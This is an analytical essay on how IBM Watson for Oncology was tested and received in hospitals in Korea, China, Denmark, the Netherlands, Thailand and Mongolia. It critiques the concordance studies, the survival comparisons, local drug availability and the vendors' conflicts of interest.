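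That would be an improvement where the senior doctor was out of date. But the evidence the program showed did not always apply to the patient. In Busan, Taewoo Kang found that it had supported a taxane with a study of patients whose cancer had spread further. A junior doctor who relied on such a study could have won an argument against a senior doctor who was right. The program's grades also came from senior doctors, who worked in New York and were not present to answer questions.

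In 2018, Lee and Lee surveyed 285 patients at what they call "G Hospital," which must be Gil because they describe it as Watson's first Korean user. Of the 129 patients whose team used Watson, 86.8 percent said their opinion of the hospital had improved, compared with 71.2 percent of the 156 whose team did not. The Watson group also rated the clarity of explanations slightly higher, 9.53 out of 10 compared with 9.24.

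Doctors decided whether to use Watson, and those who liked it may also have been the ones who explained things more carefully. Stage IV was also the most common stage in the group without Watson and the least common in the group with it. The survey did not measure whether patients got better treatment, but it is modest evidence that the program helped the hospital's reputation, one of the reasons for buying it.

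### Colon and stomach cancer at Gil

Gil's doctors published several comparisons of the program's advice with their own decisions. *Use of a cognitive computing system for treatment* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017), a conference abstract co-written by Andrew Norden of IBM, reported early results for colon and stomach cancer. *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology, a Cognitive Computing Decision Support System* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2018) covered the most patients, all treated for colon cancer between 2009 and 2016. Kim and colleagues studied colorectal patients from the program's first months at Gil. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) covered patients with advanced stomach cancer from 2016 and 2017.

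| Study | Patients | "Recommended" only | "For consideration" included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | 340, colon | Not reported | 73% |
| Lee and colleagues | 656, colon | 48.9% | 65.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | 69, colorectal | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| Shin and colleagues | 185, stomach | Not reported | 49% |
| Choi and colleagues | 65, stomach | 41.5% | 87.7% |

The doctors' choice was in the green group for fewer than half the patients in all three studies that reported this figure. Results under the looser rule varied much more, even within one hospital. Kim and colleagues also give 88.4 percent in their conclusion, but their count of 60 out of 69 patients works out to 87.0 percent.

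In colon cancer, Lee and colleagues found that the green recommendation matched the treatment for 63.8 percent of patients under 70 but only 20.2 percent of older patients. Kim and colleagues offer a likely reason, although age had no significant effect among their own 69 patients. The program did not recommend oxaliplatin after age 70, because the drug can damage nerves, and it advised caution with bevacizumab. The program may therefore have recommended milder treatment than Gil's doctors gave older patients, the opposite of what Coiera suspected had happened at Manipal.

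Watson's advice may also have been right in some of these disagreements. For stage II colon cancers with a genetic feature called high microsatellite instability, the program recommended monitoring without chemotherapy, even when a patient had other risk factors. Kim and colleagues write that most doctors might give such a patient chemotherapy, but they also cite several studies in which patients with this feature did not benefit from chemotherapy based on fluorouracil, the standard drug.

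Stomach cancer is much more common in Korea than in the United States, and the two countries treat it differently. In 38 of the 65 cases that Choi and colleagues examined, the board chose a treatment other than the program's green recommendation. For 19 of these patients, the board chose S-1 alone after surgery, while the program recommended chemotherapy with radiation or a different pair of drugs. Doctors routinely used S-1 in Korea but not in the US. Korean patients with stomach cancer survive longer than Western ones, so it was not obvious that Korean doctors should follow New York's practice, though earlier diagnosis may also explain the difference in survival.

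The 87.7 percent agreement in the same paper is doubtful. It leaves only 8 patients whose treatment was in neither the green nor the orange group, but 19 patients were given S-1 alone, a drug that Choi and colleagues say was not in the program. If the program could not list S-1, agreement was at most 46 of 65, or 71 percent. In another passage, however, the program recommends S-1 in a combination, so it may have included the drug. The paper is also unclear about whether the board decided before or after seeing the program's options. If it decided afterwards, the program may have influenced some of the decisions that agreed with it.

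The paper's text also contradicts its own counts on advanced disease. It describes stage IV or recurrent cancers as more likely to match, and Wu and colleagues repeat this in their review, but the green recommendation matched for 6 of 25 such patients, compared with 15 of 19 at stage III.

Konyang University Hospital in Daejeon had a similar problem with stomach cancer. Korea Biomedical Review reported that overall agreement for 279 patients was above 90 percent, but agreement for stomach cancer was 50 percent. Only 12 of the patients had stomach cancer, while 142 had breast cancer, so the stomach cancer cases hardly affected the overall figure. Agreement was higher in a larger Korean study included in Wu and colleagues' review, at 87 percent for 322 stomach cancer patients, including 73 percent in the green group.

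### When insurance began to cover newer drugs

The Gil colon cancer study shows most clearly that agreement could change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. During the study period, Korea's national insurance began to cover biologic drugs for metastatic colorectal cancer. These drugs, such as bevacizumab and cetuximab, are antibodies that doctors usually add to chemotherapy. Wu and colleagues report that agreement in metastatic disease fell from 64.2 percent to 20.3 percent after the change.

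Suppose Gil had treated 100 such patients before the change and 100 after it. In the first group, insurance did not cover a biologic drug for most patients, so the doctors usually gave chemotherapy alone. The program also tended to recommend chemotherapy alone, and its recommendation matched the doctors' choice for 64 patients. In the second group, the doctors could add a biologic drug, and often did. The program still tended to recommend chemotherapy alone, and its recommendation matched the doctors' choice for only 20 patients.

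Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to earlier versions of the program, which they say kept recommending older treatments after 2013. But Gil had no access to the program until September 2016. Its researchers must have entered the patients from both periods after that, probably into much the same version, so it was the doctors' choices that changed and not the program's advice.

The 64.2 percent agreement was partly a coincidence, because Korean doctors had avoided the biologic drugs when insurance did not pay for them, while the program ranked the drugs low for some other reason. A hospital that tested the program only on earlier patients would have found reasonable agreement and might have bought it, even though it no longer fit the way the hospital's doctors worked.

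The reason the program ranked these drugs low is less clear. MSK's doctors and IBM's engineers were slow to update it, but that may not explain the low ranking of bevacizumab, which was not new in 2016. Kim and colleagues noted that the program rated the evidence for one common combination of chemotherapy and cetuximab as weak. Its trainers may have judged the benefit too small, and the agreement figures cannot show whether they were right.

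The program's fixed recommendations also did not always match what Korean insurance covered. In metastatic colon cancer, the insurance paid for drugs that the program did not prefer. In stomach cancer, the program recommended combinations that the insurance did not cover, and three patients in Choi and colleagues' study refused a biologic drug because of the cost. In stage IV rectal cancer, the program and Gil's board both recommended the drug regorafenib, but some patients received older chemotherapy because they would have had to pay for regorafenib themselves.

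Insurance rules change separately from medical evidence, so adding more medical journals to the program would not have fixed this. Someone had to enter each country's rules and keep them current. IBM had promised at the launch to adapt the program to Korean guidelines, and Shin and colleagues wrote in 2017 that this customization was available. In 2019, Choi and colleagues were still recommending it as an improvement, though their patients were from the program's first years at Gil.

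### Chemotherapy for early breast cancer

A breast cancer study at Gil found a pattern much like the one that had puzzled Kang. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Gene expression assay and Watson for Oncology for optimization of treatment*, examined 95 women with early cancers that were sensitive to estrogen and negative for HER2. All of them could take hormone treatment, and the difficult decision was whether to add chemotherapy. The program recommended it for 78 of them, but only about a quarter received it. Tumor size influenced the program's advice most, while the doctors' decisions depended mainly on whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes, which it had not in 83 of the women.

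The paper reports agreement of 23.2 percent, the lowest figure for breast cancer among the Watson studies in Wu and colleagues' review. That figure is probably a mistake, since the paper gives the same number as the share of women who received chemotherapy. Its other figures imply that the program and the doctors agreed on chemotherapy for 23 of the 95 women and on no chemotherapy for another 15, a total of 38, or 40 percent, which is still poor.

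The researchers then entered the results of EndoPredict, a test that measures the activity of certain genes in the tumor to estimate the risk of the cancer returning elsewhere in the body. The program stopped recommending chemotherapy for 44 women and began recommending it for 5 others. Agreement rose to about 85 percent, going by the paper's accuracy figures. IBM had designed the program for a different gene test, which has three risk levels where EndoPredict has two, so the researchers had to enter EndoPredict results in place of that test's results.

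Much of the original disagreement therefore came from missing information. The program treated the gene test as optional, so a doctor who left the field empty would have seen chemotherapy recommended with a green label, even though many of these women did not need it. The researchers wanted IBM to require the test in the program's calculation.

According to Scientific American, researchers reported at a 2017 conference in South Korea that national insurance did not cover the breast cancer treatment the program recommended most often. Kang still hoped the program would improve and described it as being in its "toddler stage."

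### Thyroid surgery

Agreement could also be low because surgeons learned something after the program gave its advice. *Adequacy and Effectiveness of Watson For Oncology* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared the program's green recommendations with the operations that 50 thyroid cancer patients had at Ilsan Hospital in 2018. The recommendation matched the operation for 24 patients (48 percent), but for only one of the six at stage III.

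In 24 of the 26 mismatches, the surgeon acted on something found during the operation that no adviser could have known from the scans alone. In 16 of these cases, the surgeon found and removed enlarged lymph nodes, although earlier scans had shown nothing suspicious. In the other 8, the program recommended removing the whole thyroid because the cancer seemed to have grown beyond it, but the surgeon found that it had not and removed only half. Excluding these 24 patients makes the result look much better for the program, which agreed with the surgeons in 24 of the remaining 26 cases.

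Yun and colleagues therefore warn that an inexperienced surgeon who followed the program's advice regardless of what the operation revealed could remove too much of the thyroid or leave cancerous lymph nodes behind. In a larger Korean study of 207 thyroid patients, listed by Wu and colleagues, agreement was 77 percent and was again lower at stage III.

### What became of the contracts

The consortium had expected the number of Korean hospitals using Watson to rise from seven to ten. Lee and Lee count nine, including Gil. Song (2019) reported in *Konyang University Hospital adds Watson for genomic data analysis* that by June 2019 the program was "quickly losing popularity in local hospitals," but did not name the hospitals or give their reasons.

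Song wrote the article when Konyang, which had used Watson for Oncology since April 2017, was buying Watson for Genomics as well. The hospital's director, Choi Won-jun, said it would use both programs. Konyang justified the purchase with the University of North Carolina study, which had tested only the genomics program.

In August 2020, Lee and Lee described Watson for Oncology as in use in Korea, but their survey was two years old, so it is weak evidence that hospitals were still using the program. In January 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *AI may excel in task-level skills* presented Watson as a typical example of a medical AI venture that had struggled.

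## Chinese hospitals: drug availability, changed decisions and survival

Half of the 26 Watson studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed came from China, and together they covered more than 6,000 patients. In August 2016, HospiMedica's *IBM Watson to Improve Cancer Treatment in China* reported that 21 Chinese hospitals would adopt the program through the company Hangzhou Cognitive Care. The program arrived in March 2017. By September 2018 it served more than 70 institutions and had processed the cases of over 10,000 patients, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients*, a lung cancer study from Changsha.

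### Seven cancers, 362 patients

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice*, compared the program's advice with their tumor board's decisions for seven types of cancer. They entered the patients' data between April and October 2017 and counted both green and orange treatments as matches.

| Cancer | Patients | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
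| Ovarian | 24 | 96% |
| Lung | 113 | Just above 80% |
| Breast | 120 | Just above 80% |
| Rectal | 24 | 74% |
| Colon | 25 | 64% |
| Cervical | 14 | 64% |
| Stomach | 42 | 12% |

These are the researchers' own percentages. Wu and colleagues report lower figures for breast (64 percent), colon (40 percent) and cervical cancer (50 percent) and do not explain the difference.

Most of the ranking is unreliable because the groups are so small. The ovarian figure is based on 23 matches out of 24, and two more mismatches would have lowered it to 88 percent. For cervical cancer, 9 of 14 matched, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 84 percent. Stomach cancer is the exception, because only 5 of 42 patients matched and, even with a generous allowance for chance, the true rate is no higher than about 25 percent.

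In the other 37 stomach cancer cases, the program did not list the board's treatment at all. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) identified the main gap in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, a study of 235 stomach cancer patients in Qingdao. Agreement was 54.5 percent, and 55 of the 107 mismatched patients had received S-1 with oxaliplatin, a combination missing from the program. Chinese doctors, like Korean ones, used S-1 routinely. If the program had offered the combination, agreement would have been 77.9 percent.

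### Drugs that only one country had

Some drugs were sold in China but not in the United States, so Watson, which was trained in New York, did not include them. In the Beijing study of advanced lung cancer, *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, 28 of the patients whose treatment did not match Watson's recommendations had taken icotinib or nedaplatin. Watson listed closely related drugs, gefitinib and cisplatin. When the researchers counted these patients as matches, agreement rose from 73.3 to 90.3 percent.

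The program also preferred drugs that Chinese patients could not get. Osimertinib was the only first treatment it graded green for lung cancers with certain EGFR mutations, but Chinese regulators had approved the drug for a narrower group of patients. The Beijing doctors therefore used older drugs graded orange.

Under the looser rule for a match, such cases count as agreement. *Concordance of treatment recommendations for metastatic non-small-cell lung cancer* (You, Gao and colleagues, 2020) compared the program's recommendations with the treatments given to 310 patients in Xi'an, and 85 percent matched. But according to *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023), only 20 percent of patients with adenocarcinoma, the type in which EGFR mutations are most common, had received a green treatment, and 68 percent had received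 an orange one. The Xi'an paper lists Hangzhou Cognitive, the company that supplied the program, among its authors' affiliations.

In Changsha, the doctors and the program agreed on treatment for 65.8 percent of 149 patients. In 34 of the 51 mismatches, the program recommended chemotherapy and radiation at the same time, while the doctors gave one after the other because they thought Chinese patients often could not tolerate both together. In another seven, the patients had received one of two Chinese drugs, icotinib or Endostar. The researchers calculated that agreement would reach 93.2 percent if all 41 of these treatments counted as matches.

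That adjustment is less convincing than the one in Beijing. Replacing a drug with a close relative hardly changes the treatment, but whether to give two treatments together or one after the other is a medical choice that can affect side effects and survival. Almost any agreement figure will rise above 90 percent if researchers count the most common disagreements as matches.

The 2019 conference abstract *Reasons for discordance in treatment approaches* (Liang, Li and colleagues, with IBM co-authors) looked for common causes of disagreement between Watson and doctors across 11 Chinese studies. Nine of the studies gave reasons. Seven of those nine mentioned drugs that were unavailable or that doctors used for unapproved purposes, three mentioned differences in how doctors combined or timed treatments, and two mentioned preferences, including cost. Because the abstract counts studies rather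 than patients, it doesn't show how many patients each reason affected.

### Metastatic breast cancer

Wu and colleagues summarize a breast cancer study by Zhao and colleagues. Among 102 women with metastatic disease, the tumor board's choice matched the program's green or orange treatments in only 27.5 percent of cases.

| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Match | 28 |
| Program recommended a CDK4/6 inhibitor, not yet approved in China | 30 |
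| Patient refused the recommended treatment because insurance did not cover it | 4 |
| Program recommended one chemotherapy drug, the board a combination | 32 |
| Other differences over chemotherapy | 8 |

CDK4/6 inhibitors block proteins that cancer cells need in order to divide. The Chinese doctors could not have prescribed them, so those 30 cases are not evidence of medical disagreement, and the four refusals over cost are similar. If China had approved and paid for every drug, and the doctors and patients had then followed the program's advice, agreement would have risen to 62 of 102, or 61 percent.

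In the remaining 40 cases, the board and the program disagreed on medical grounds, mostly over whether to give one chemotherapy drug or several at once. Adding Chinese drugs and prices to the program would not have settled that. Combinations tend to shrink tumors more often but cause more side effects, and the doctors at Manipal had also leaned toward the more aggressive choice.

Access mattered even less in women who had already had surgery for earlier cancers. In the same study, treatment matched Watson's recommendation for 77 percent of 200 such patients. Of the 46 mismatches, 32 came from different decisions about chemotherapy and nine from patients refusing treatment because insurance did not pay for it.

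### Ten oncologists and 1,977 patients

*Artificial intelligence treatment decision support for complex breast cancer among oncologists* (Xu, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2019), the largest Chinese study, also tested whether doctors would act on the program's advice. It used 1,977 cases from a national database, all patients with metastatic breast cancer or a high risk of recurrence. Ten oncologists, from trainees to chief physicians, each chose treatments for about 198 of them without seeing the program's output. Their choices matched its recommended treatment in 56 percent of cases.

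After seeing the program's options, the oncologists changed their answers for 105 patients, or 5 percent. They had disagreed with the program about roughly 870 patients, so they kept their original choice in at least about seven out of eight disagreements. Manipal's tumor board and the non-specialists in New Jersey had changed a larger share of their decisions.

Nearly three-quarters of the changes involved hormone-sensitive cancers, and more than half involved the first treatment for metastatic disease. In 63 percent of the changed cases, the doctors said the treatment options themselves led them to reconsider. In 23 percent they cited facts about the patient that the program had highlighted, and in 13 percent they cited its reasoning.

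The changes raised adherence to the NCCN guidelines by 0.5 percent, or about 10 patients. Since there were 105 changes, the doctors must have mostly swapped one acceptable treatment for another, or else the gains and losses largely canceled out. The cases came from a database, so the doctors' choices did not affect anyone's care, and nobody measured whether the new choices were better for patients.

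The doctors' first answers followed the NCCN guidelines in 96 percent of cases, which left little room to improve by this measure. The program followed the guidelines in 82 percent of cases, so doctors who adopted all of its recommendations would have departed from them more often. The three trainees agreed with the program most, at 68 percent, but followed the guidelines least, at 93 percent.

Wu and colleagues list the doctors' reasons for disagreeing:

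- **Their clinical judgment differed:** 48 percent.
- **The advice was inconsistent with NCCN guidelines:** 33 percent.
- **The treatment was not available in China:** 11 percent.
- **The program did not include the treatment they wanted:** 8 percent.

The complaint about the guidelines, made in a third of the 870 disagreements (about 290 cases), fits the researchers' own finding that the program departed from the guidelines in about 356 cases. This also supports Andrew Norden's 2017 warning about MSK's departures from the guidelines. The Dutch test on colon cancer had found no such conflict, so the problem probably varied between cancers and stages.

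Drugs missing from the program or unavailable in China explain only 19 percent of the disagreements in this study. Chinese researchers often concluded that the program mainly needed local drugs and guidelines, which was reasonable for stomach cancer. In complex breast cancer, the doctors more often thought the advice was wrong for the patient or contrary to the American guidelines.

Some of the investigators were affiliated with IBM Watson Health, according to MDedge's *Oncologists agree with AI treatment decisions about half the time*. The investigators called the 56 percent "encouraging" because the cases were hard, but doctors most need to know whether the advice is sound when a case is hard.

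### Shanghai doctors correct the program

*Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* describes how doctors at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai compared their decisions with the program's, reviewed the disagreements and sent suggestions to the people who maintained it. In March 2017 the doctors asked the maintainers to stop it recommending chemotherapy after surgery for patients over 80, and the change was made that month. In May they asked for it to weigh the risk factors in stage II cancers, and that change took until January 2018. Two other requests were still pending when the researchers wrote their paper.

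The doctors also found that early versions listed irinotecan as an option after surgery for stage II and III cancers, although neither the Chinese nor the NCCN guidelines recommended it outside trials. A later version corrected this.

Overall, the program's advice agreed with the doctors' decisions for 91 percent of 250 patients. Agreement rose over time in most treatment groups, partly because people had edited the program after complaints from this hospital, which brought its advice closer to the practice of the doctors testing it. The researchers took the rise as a sign that the program could learn, but a hospital with different practices might not have seen the same gain.

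### Survival in Qingdao

Three Chinese teams compared how long patients lived. In Qingdao, Tian and colleagues followed their 235 stomach cancer patients until January 2019. Those whose treatment matched the program's advice survived an average of 30.0 months, and the others 16.4 months. These averages are rough, because only 70 patients had died by then and nobody could have been followed for more than about three years.

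In all three studies, doctors had chosen the treatments without using the program. The results could therefore show at most that treatments on its list worked better than other treatments, not that consulting it helped anyone.

Cancer stage can affect both survival and how often doctors agree with the program, so a link between agreement and survival does not show that the program's advice helped patients live longer. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with early cancer and 100 with advanced cancer. The program's advice matches the doctors' choice for 80 of the early patients and 40 of the advanced ones. After two years, 80 percent of the early patients and 30 percent of the advanced ones are alive, whether or not their treatment matched the advice.

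| | Matched | Alive after two years | Not matched | Alive after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cancer | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Advanced cancer | 40 | 12 (30%) | 60 | 18 (30%) |
| **All patients** | **120** | **76 (63%)** | **80** | **34 (43%)** |

Survival is 20 percentage points higher among patients whose treatment matched Watson's recommendation, but matching did not affect anyone's survival. Two-thirds of the matched group had early cancer, compared with a quarter of the other group. There is no survival gap between the groups when patients are compared at the same stage.

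The Qingdao patients showed the same kind of imbalance. Agreement fell from 77 percent at stage I to 48 percent at stage IV. Of the matched patients, 21 percent were at stage I or II, compared with 8 percent of the others. Tian and colleagues adjusted for stage, HER2 status and how abnormal the tumor cells looked. Matched patients had a 69 percent lower risk of death at any given time before the adjustment and a 63 percent lower risk after it. The paper's abstract gives the 69 percent figure as if it were the adjusted one.

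Recorded stage therefore explains only a little of the gap. But the four stages are broad, and patients within one stage can have very different prospects. Lymph node spread was in the highest category for 52 percent of the unmatched patients and 38 percent of the matched ones. The adjustment did not include this separately, and it also left out age, general fitness and other illnesses, although the unmatched patients were not older or noticeably less fit. Among patients at stage IV, survival did not differ significantly between the two groups.

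The treatments patients received give another reason to doubt that following the program's advice would have saved lives. More than half of the unmatched patients (55) had received S-1 with oxaliplatin, which Tian and colleagues consider a reasonable alternative to a combination the program did offer. If they are right, these patients would have gained little from switching. A 63 percent reduction in the risk of death would be a remarkable result for a new cancer drug, and it seems unlikely to have come from choosing between two similar combinations.

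### Survival in colorectal cancer

In Shanghai, about 23 of the 250 patients had treatment that did not match the program's recommendation, and half of them had died by 29 months. In the matched group, more than half were still alive when the study ended. The researchers did not adjust the comparison for any differences between the groups. They thought that worse disease and older age had probably played a crucial role, but suggested that the program might help doctors make decisions with better outcomes. Age could easily have produced such a gap, because doctors often chose not to give patients over 80 the chemotherapy that the program recommended, and people of that age die sooner for many reasons.

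The other colorectal study covered 175 patients, 66.9 percent of whom received treatment that matched Watson's advice. Wu and colleagues report that, after statistical adjustment, patients whose treatment did not match had 2.8 times the risk of death, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 6.1. The odds of a match at stage IV were about an eighth of those at the earliest stage studied. Wu and colleagues warn that this could have distorted the survival comparison, since patients with advanced cancer were also more likely to die.

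## Denmark, Thailand and Mongolia: the same advice in hospitals with different expertise

The value of Watson for Oncology depended heavily on the expertise of the doctors reading its advice. Cancer specialists at Denmark's leading hospital, Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, tested the program and rejected it. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok used it alongside its own experienced oncologists. UB Songdo Hospital in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia, had no oncologists, and its doctors followed the advice almost every time.

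### Thirty cases in Copenhagen

In September 2017, Scientific American reported that doctors at Rigshospitalet had agreed with the program in about 33 percent of cases in an unpublished study, and that the hospital had decided not to buy it. The next month, The Copenhagen Post's *Computer system could kill rather than cure, doctors warn* (2017), citing the Danish newspaper Ingeniøren, reported that at least a third of the program's suggestions for 31 patients were completely wrong. Leif Panduro Jensen, who ran the hospital's cancer center, said the program had suggested drugs that would have killed the patient if given again.

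A joint report by IBM Danmark and the Capital Region of Denmark (Region Hovedstaden), *Kunstig intelligens og innovation i sundhedsvæsenet*, had already given more exact figures in February 2017. Three oncologists tried the program on 30 cases between August and November 2016.

| Cancer | Cases | Doctors' choice "recommended" | "For consideration" | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
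| Lung | 11 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Colon | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Rectal | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **All** | **30** | **8 (27%)** | **14 (47%)** | **8 (27%)** |

The "33 percent" is probably a rounded version of the 27 percent. Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020), in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*, interviewed people involved in the test. One doctor told them that the advice was seriously flawed for a third of patients, acceptable but not what the doctors would have chosen for another third, and in complete agreement with theirs for the rest.

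Scientific American contrasted the Danish result with agreement as high as 96 percent elsewhere, but the higher figures usually counted orange treatments as matches. Copenhagen's agreement was 73 percent when orange treatments were counted, the same as in Manipal's first comparison. The Danish doctors chose the green treatment less often, in 27 percent of cases compared with 46 percent at Manipal. But with only 30 cases, the true Danish rate could be from about 14 to 44 percent.

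The two hospitals drew opposite conclusions from similar figures because they wanted different things from Watson. S. P. Somashekhar of Manipal told STAT that for every case his tumor board discussed, there were five it had no time for. A program that usually listed a sensible treatment could help with those. Jensen wanted help choosing treatments "at a very high level of specialisation," and thought the technology was nowhere near that level.

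### What the Danish doctors objected to

The program suggested more FOLFOX, a chemotherapy combination that includes oxaliplatin, for one patient in the test who had already received 11 rounds of it. The patient had nerve damage, and the cancer had grown despite the treatment. For another patient, the program recommended FOLFOX alone, while the Danish doctors would have added panitumumab, an antibody similar to cetuximab. At Gil in South Korea, the program also ranked such antibodies lower than the doctors did.

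IBM's clinical staff and the Danish oncologists discussed the disagreements afterward. They listed differences between American and European guidelines, different views of the same evidence, missing recent articles and plain errors in an unfinished product. They also noted that nobody had trained the program for patients whose treatment had lasted years, which could explain the FOLFOX mistake.

Jensen told STAT that the program put too much weight on American studies and too little on European and international ones. A Danish doctor told Tupasela and Di Nucci that the Americans treated some "studies we completely discard in Europe" as important. The Danish doctors trusted Nordic research more because the Nordic countries keep cancer registries that cover the whole population.

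MSK replied that the literature it supplied included international journals such as the Lancet and the European Journal of Cancer. This does not answer Jensen, because a European journal can publish American studies, and the articles did not determine the grades. But the Danish argument about registries is also weak, because registries show how a whole country's patients fare, while a well-run randomized trial is better for comparing two treatments, even in a country that has a registry. The Danes' stronger point was that their own expert panels had already weighed the international evidence for Danish patients, and the program gave no reasons that would let them check MSK's different conclusions.

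The joint report does not explain how the oncologists picked the cases, how advanced the cancers were, or whether they chose a treatment before seeing the program's answer, though IBM wrote a separate, fuller evaluation for the region. If the oncologists picked unusually hard cases, the low agreement reveals little about ordinary patients. It is also unclear which drugs Jensen thought would have been fatal. The joint report does not mention a fatal suggestion, and the patient who had received FOLFOX may not be the one he meant.

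The test was also smaller than planned. Region Hovedstaden's *Kognitive teknologier og innovation i sundhedsvæsenet*, the 2016 project outline, describes a plan for a few doctors to use the program in their daily work, with weekly meetings to record how it influenced them. A larger trial with people such as medical students was supposed to follow the 30 cases, but the cancer center decided it was unnecessary after seeing the results.

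The joint report is unlikely to be biased against the program, since IBM proposed the method, managed the test and helped write up the results. The report describes the version tested as a late-stage prototype, although IBM was already selling the program to hospitals.

### Who would pay for a Danish version

The cancer center concluded that the program was not mature enough for Denmark, and probably not for the rest of Europe. The center was still willing to help develop a Danish version, as long as it paid no direct costs. IBM had said it would adapt the program for Denmark only if a Danish treatment center took part and someone in Denmark shared the cost. Jensen later said the hospital had suggested adding the newest European methods to the program and testing it again, but that this did not seem to fit IBM's plans.

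The Capital Region of Denmark remained interested in IBM and in AI. It set aside 30 million kroner over five years for joint projects with the company, according to the region's *New agreement on developing artificial intelligence in the healthcare sector*. The possible projects in the 2017 joint report included reading mammograms and advising on diabetes. The report's case for diabetes was that general practitioners treated up to 80 percent of diabetes patients and varied widely in their ability to give specialized advice, while highly skilled centers treated cancer.

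### Dutch hospitals hold back

Researchers in the Netherlands told STAT that hospitals there had not signed up because the program reflected the preferences of a few American doctors. Martijn van Oijen, an epidemiologist in Amsterdam who was involved in a national effort to evaluate such technologies, strongly believed in AI for cancer care. He said MSK was full of top specialists but had no monopoly on expertise, and that some other hospitals took a different approach. In the Dutch test on colon cancer, the program's advice often conflicted with the national guidelines, which supports his view.

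Vincent The was head of strategy and research at MRDM, a Dutch company working with IBM to bring the program to hospitals. He told STAT in June 2018 that he wanted to know "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking" and did not care whether it agreed with doctors or guidelines. He thought it was maturing but was "not at the level we need it to be." His doubts are somewhat more credible because MRDM stood to gain from the program's success.

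Watson's recommendations could challenge doctors' judgment only when they differed from it, as they often did in Copenhagen. But Tupasela and Di Nucci question whether doctors have the information they need to evaluate such advice and learn from it. Without MSK's reasons for a recommendation, a Danish or Dutch specialist had little to judge it by except the opinion they already held.

### A masked comparison in Bangkok

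Bumrungrad's early studies measured only agreement, which IBM put at 83 percent overall. In a later study, *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), experienced oncologists judged both the program's advice and the treatment that patients had received. The study covered 276 patients whom the hospital had treated between January 2017 and July 2018. Their doctors had chosen the treatments without seeing the program's advice.

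The research staff paired each treatment chosen by a doctor with one that the program graded green. There were 313 pairs, more than the number of patients, because the program sometimes recommended several treatments for one patient. A panel of the hospital's own oncologists reviewed only the pairs in which the treatments differed, in random order and without knowing which treatment came from the doctor and which from the program. The panel decided whether each treatment was acceptable, meaning that it complied with the hospital's practices. If both were acceptable, the panel could state a preference.

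| Cancer | Pairs | Identical | Both acceptable, including identical | Program's treatment unacceptable | Doctor's treatment unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 126 | 44 | 75 (59.5%) | 36 | 33 |
| Lung | 88 | 48 | 60 (68.2%) | 24 | 9 |
| Colon | 70 | 54 | 59 (84.3%) | 11 | 3 |
| Rectal | 29 | 20 | 25 (86.2%) | 4 | 2 |
| **All** | **313** | **166** | **219 (70.0%)** | **75 (24%)** | **47 (15%)** |

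The last two columns each include the pairs in which both treatments were unacceptable, so the 59.5 percent for breast cancer and 86.2 percent for rectal cancer are the shares of pairs in which both treatments were acceptable. The two treatments were identical in only 35 percent of breast cancer pairs and 69 percent of rectal cancer pairs.

The program did worse than the doctors overall, mostly because of its recommendations for lung and colon cancer. For a 75-year-old with stage II lung cancer, it recommended a drug combination that the panel considered too toxic at that age. In breast cancer, the program and the doctors did about equally well. One doctor gave a breast cancer patient only hormone treatment, but the program recommended chemotherapy, and the panel agreed that her large tumor needed it. When the panel found both treatments acceptable but preferred one, it chose the program's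 18 times and the doctor's 14 times.

This is a better test than ordinary concordance because it can show that the doctors were wrong. However, the panel's definition of "acceptable" favored the doctors, since a sound treatment from New York could fail just because Bumrungrad did not use it. The panel members may also have recognized their own hospital's habits despite the masking. They still rejected 47 of the doctors' treatments, so they were not merely defending their colleagues. Some of those treatments were probably out of date by the time the panel judged them in 2019.

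Other choices in the study's design also favored the program. The researchers included only cases for which its treatments were available in Thailand, which removed a common cause of disagreement in China. They also write that they did not evaluate pairs in which the program had several green options, all different from the doctor's choice. IBM Watson Health paid for the study, and its employees co-wrote the paper. The researchers reported openly that the panel rejected the program's advice more often than the doctors' treatments, but in their abstract they emphasized that the advice was "generally consistent" with that of oncologists outside the US.

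### Advice the doctors already had

Bumrungrad could adapt the program to local practice, as the Danish doctors had wanted. Its oncologists followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer rather than American ones. But Nan Chen, who managed the program there, told STAT that the doctors could find such changes redundant, because they already knew their own treatments and did not need to enter them into Watson only to get them back.

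Specialists therefore had little to gain from the program. It recommended treatments they considered wrong for their patients unless it was adapted to local practice, and the adapted version repeated advice they had just put into it. The problem was smaller in Taiwan, where doctors followed the same guidelines as the Americans. Jeng-Fong Chiou of the Taipei Cancer Center still expected his oncologists to adjust the advice, because his patients often received lower doses.

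Specialists could still use the program to find articles, and could share their knowledge with others through a local version. The Danish oncologists thought it might be useful in less specialized cancer departments and in training young doctors, as Chen had already seen in Ulaanbaatar.

### A hospital with no oncologists

Chen told STAT that the modified program was extremely useful at UB Songdo, where the doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time. He said patients who would otherwise have relied on generalists with little or no cancer training were getting expert advice, which he called "the kind of thing that IBM is dreaming about."

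This was probably the best use of the product, because the advice only had to be better than what a generalist would have chosen alone. Stomach cancer advice that seemed redundant to Bangkok's oncologists could be new and valuable to a doctor who had never treated the disease. But Chen's company was the majority owner of UB Songdo, so he had an interest in its success, and he gave no figures on how the patients fared. The near-perfect agreement doesn't show that the advice was good, because the doctors were copying the program's answers.

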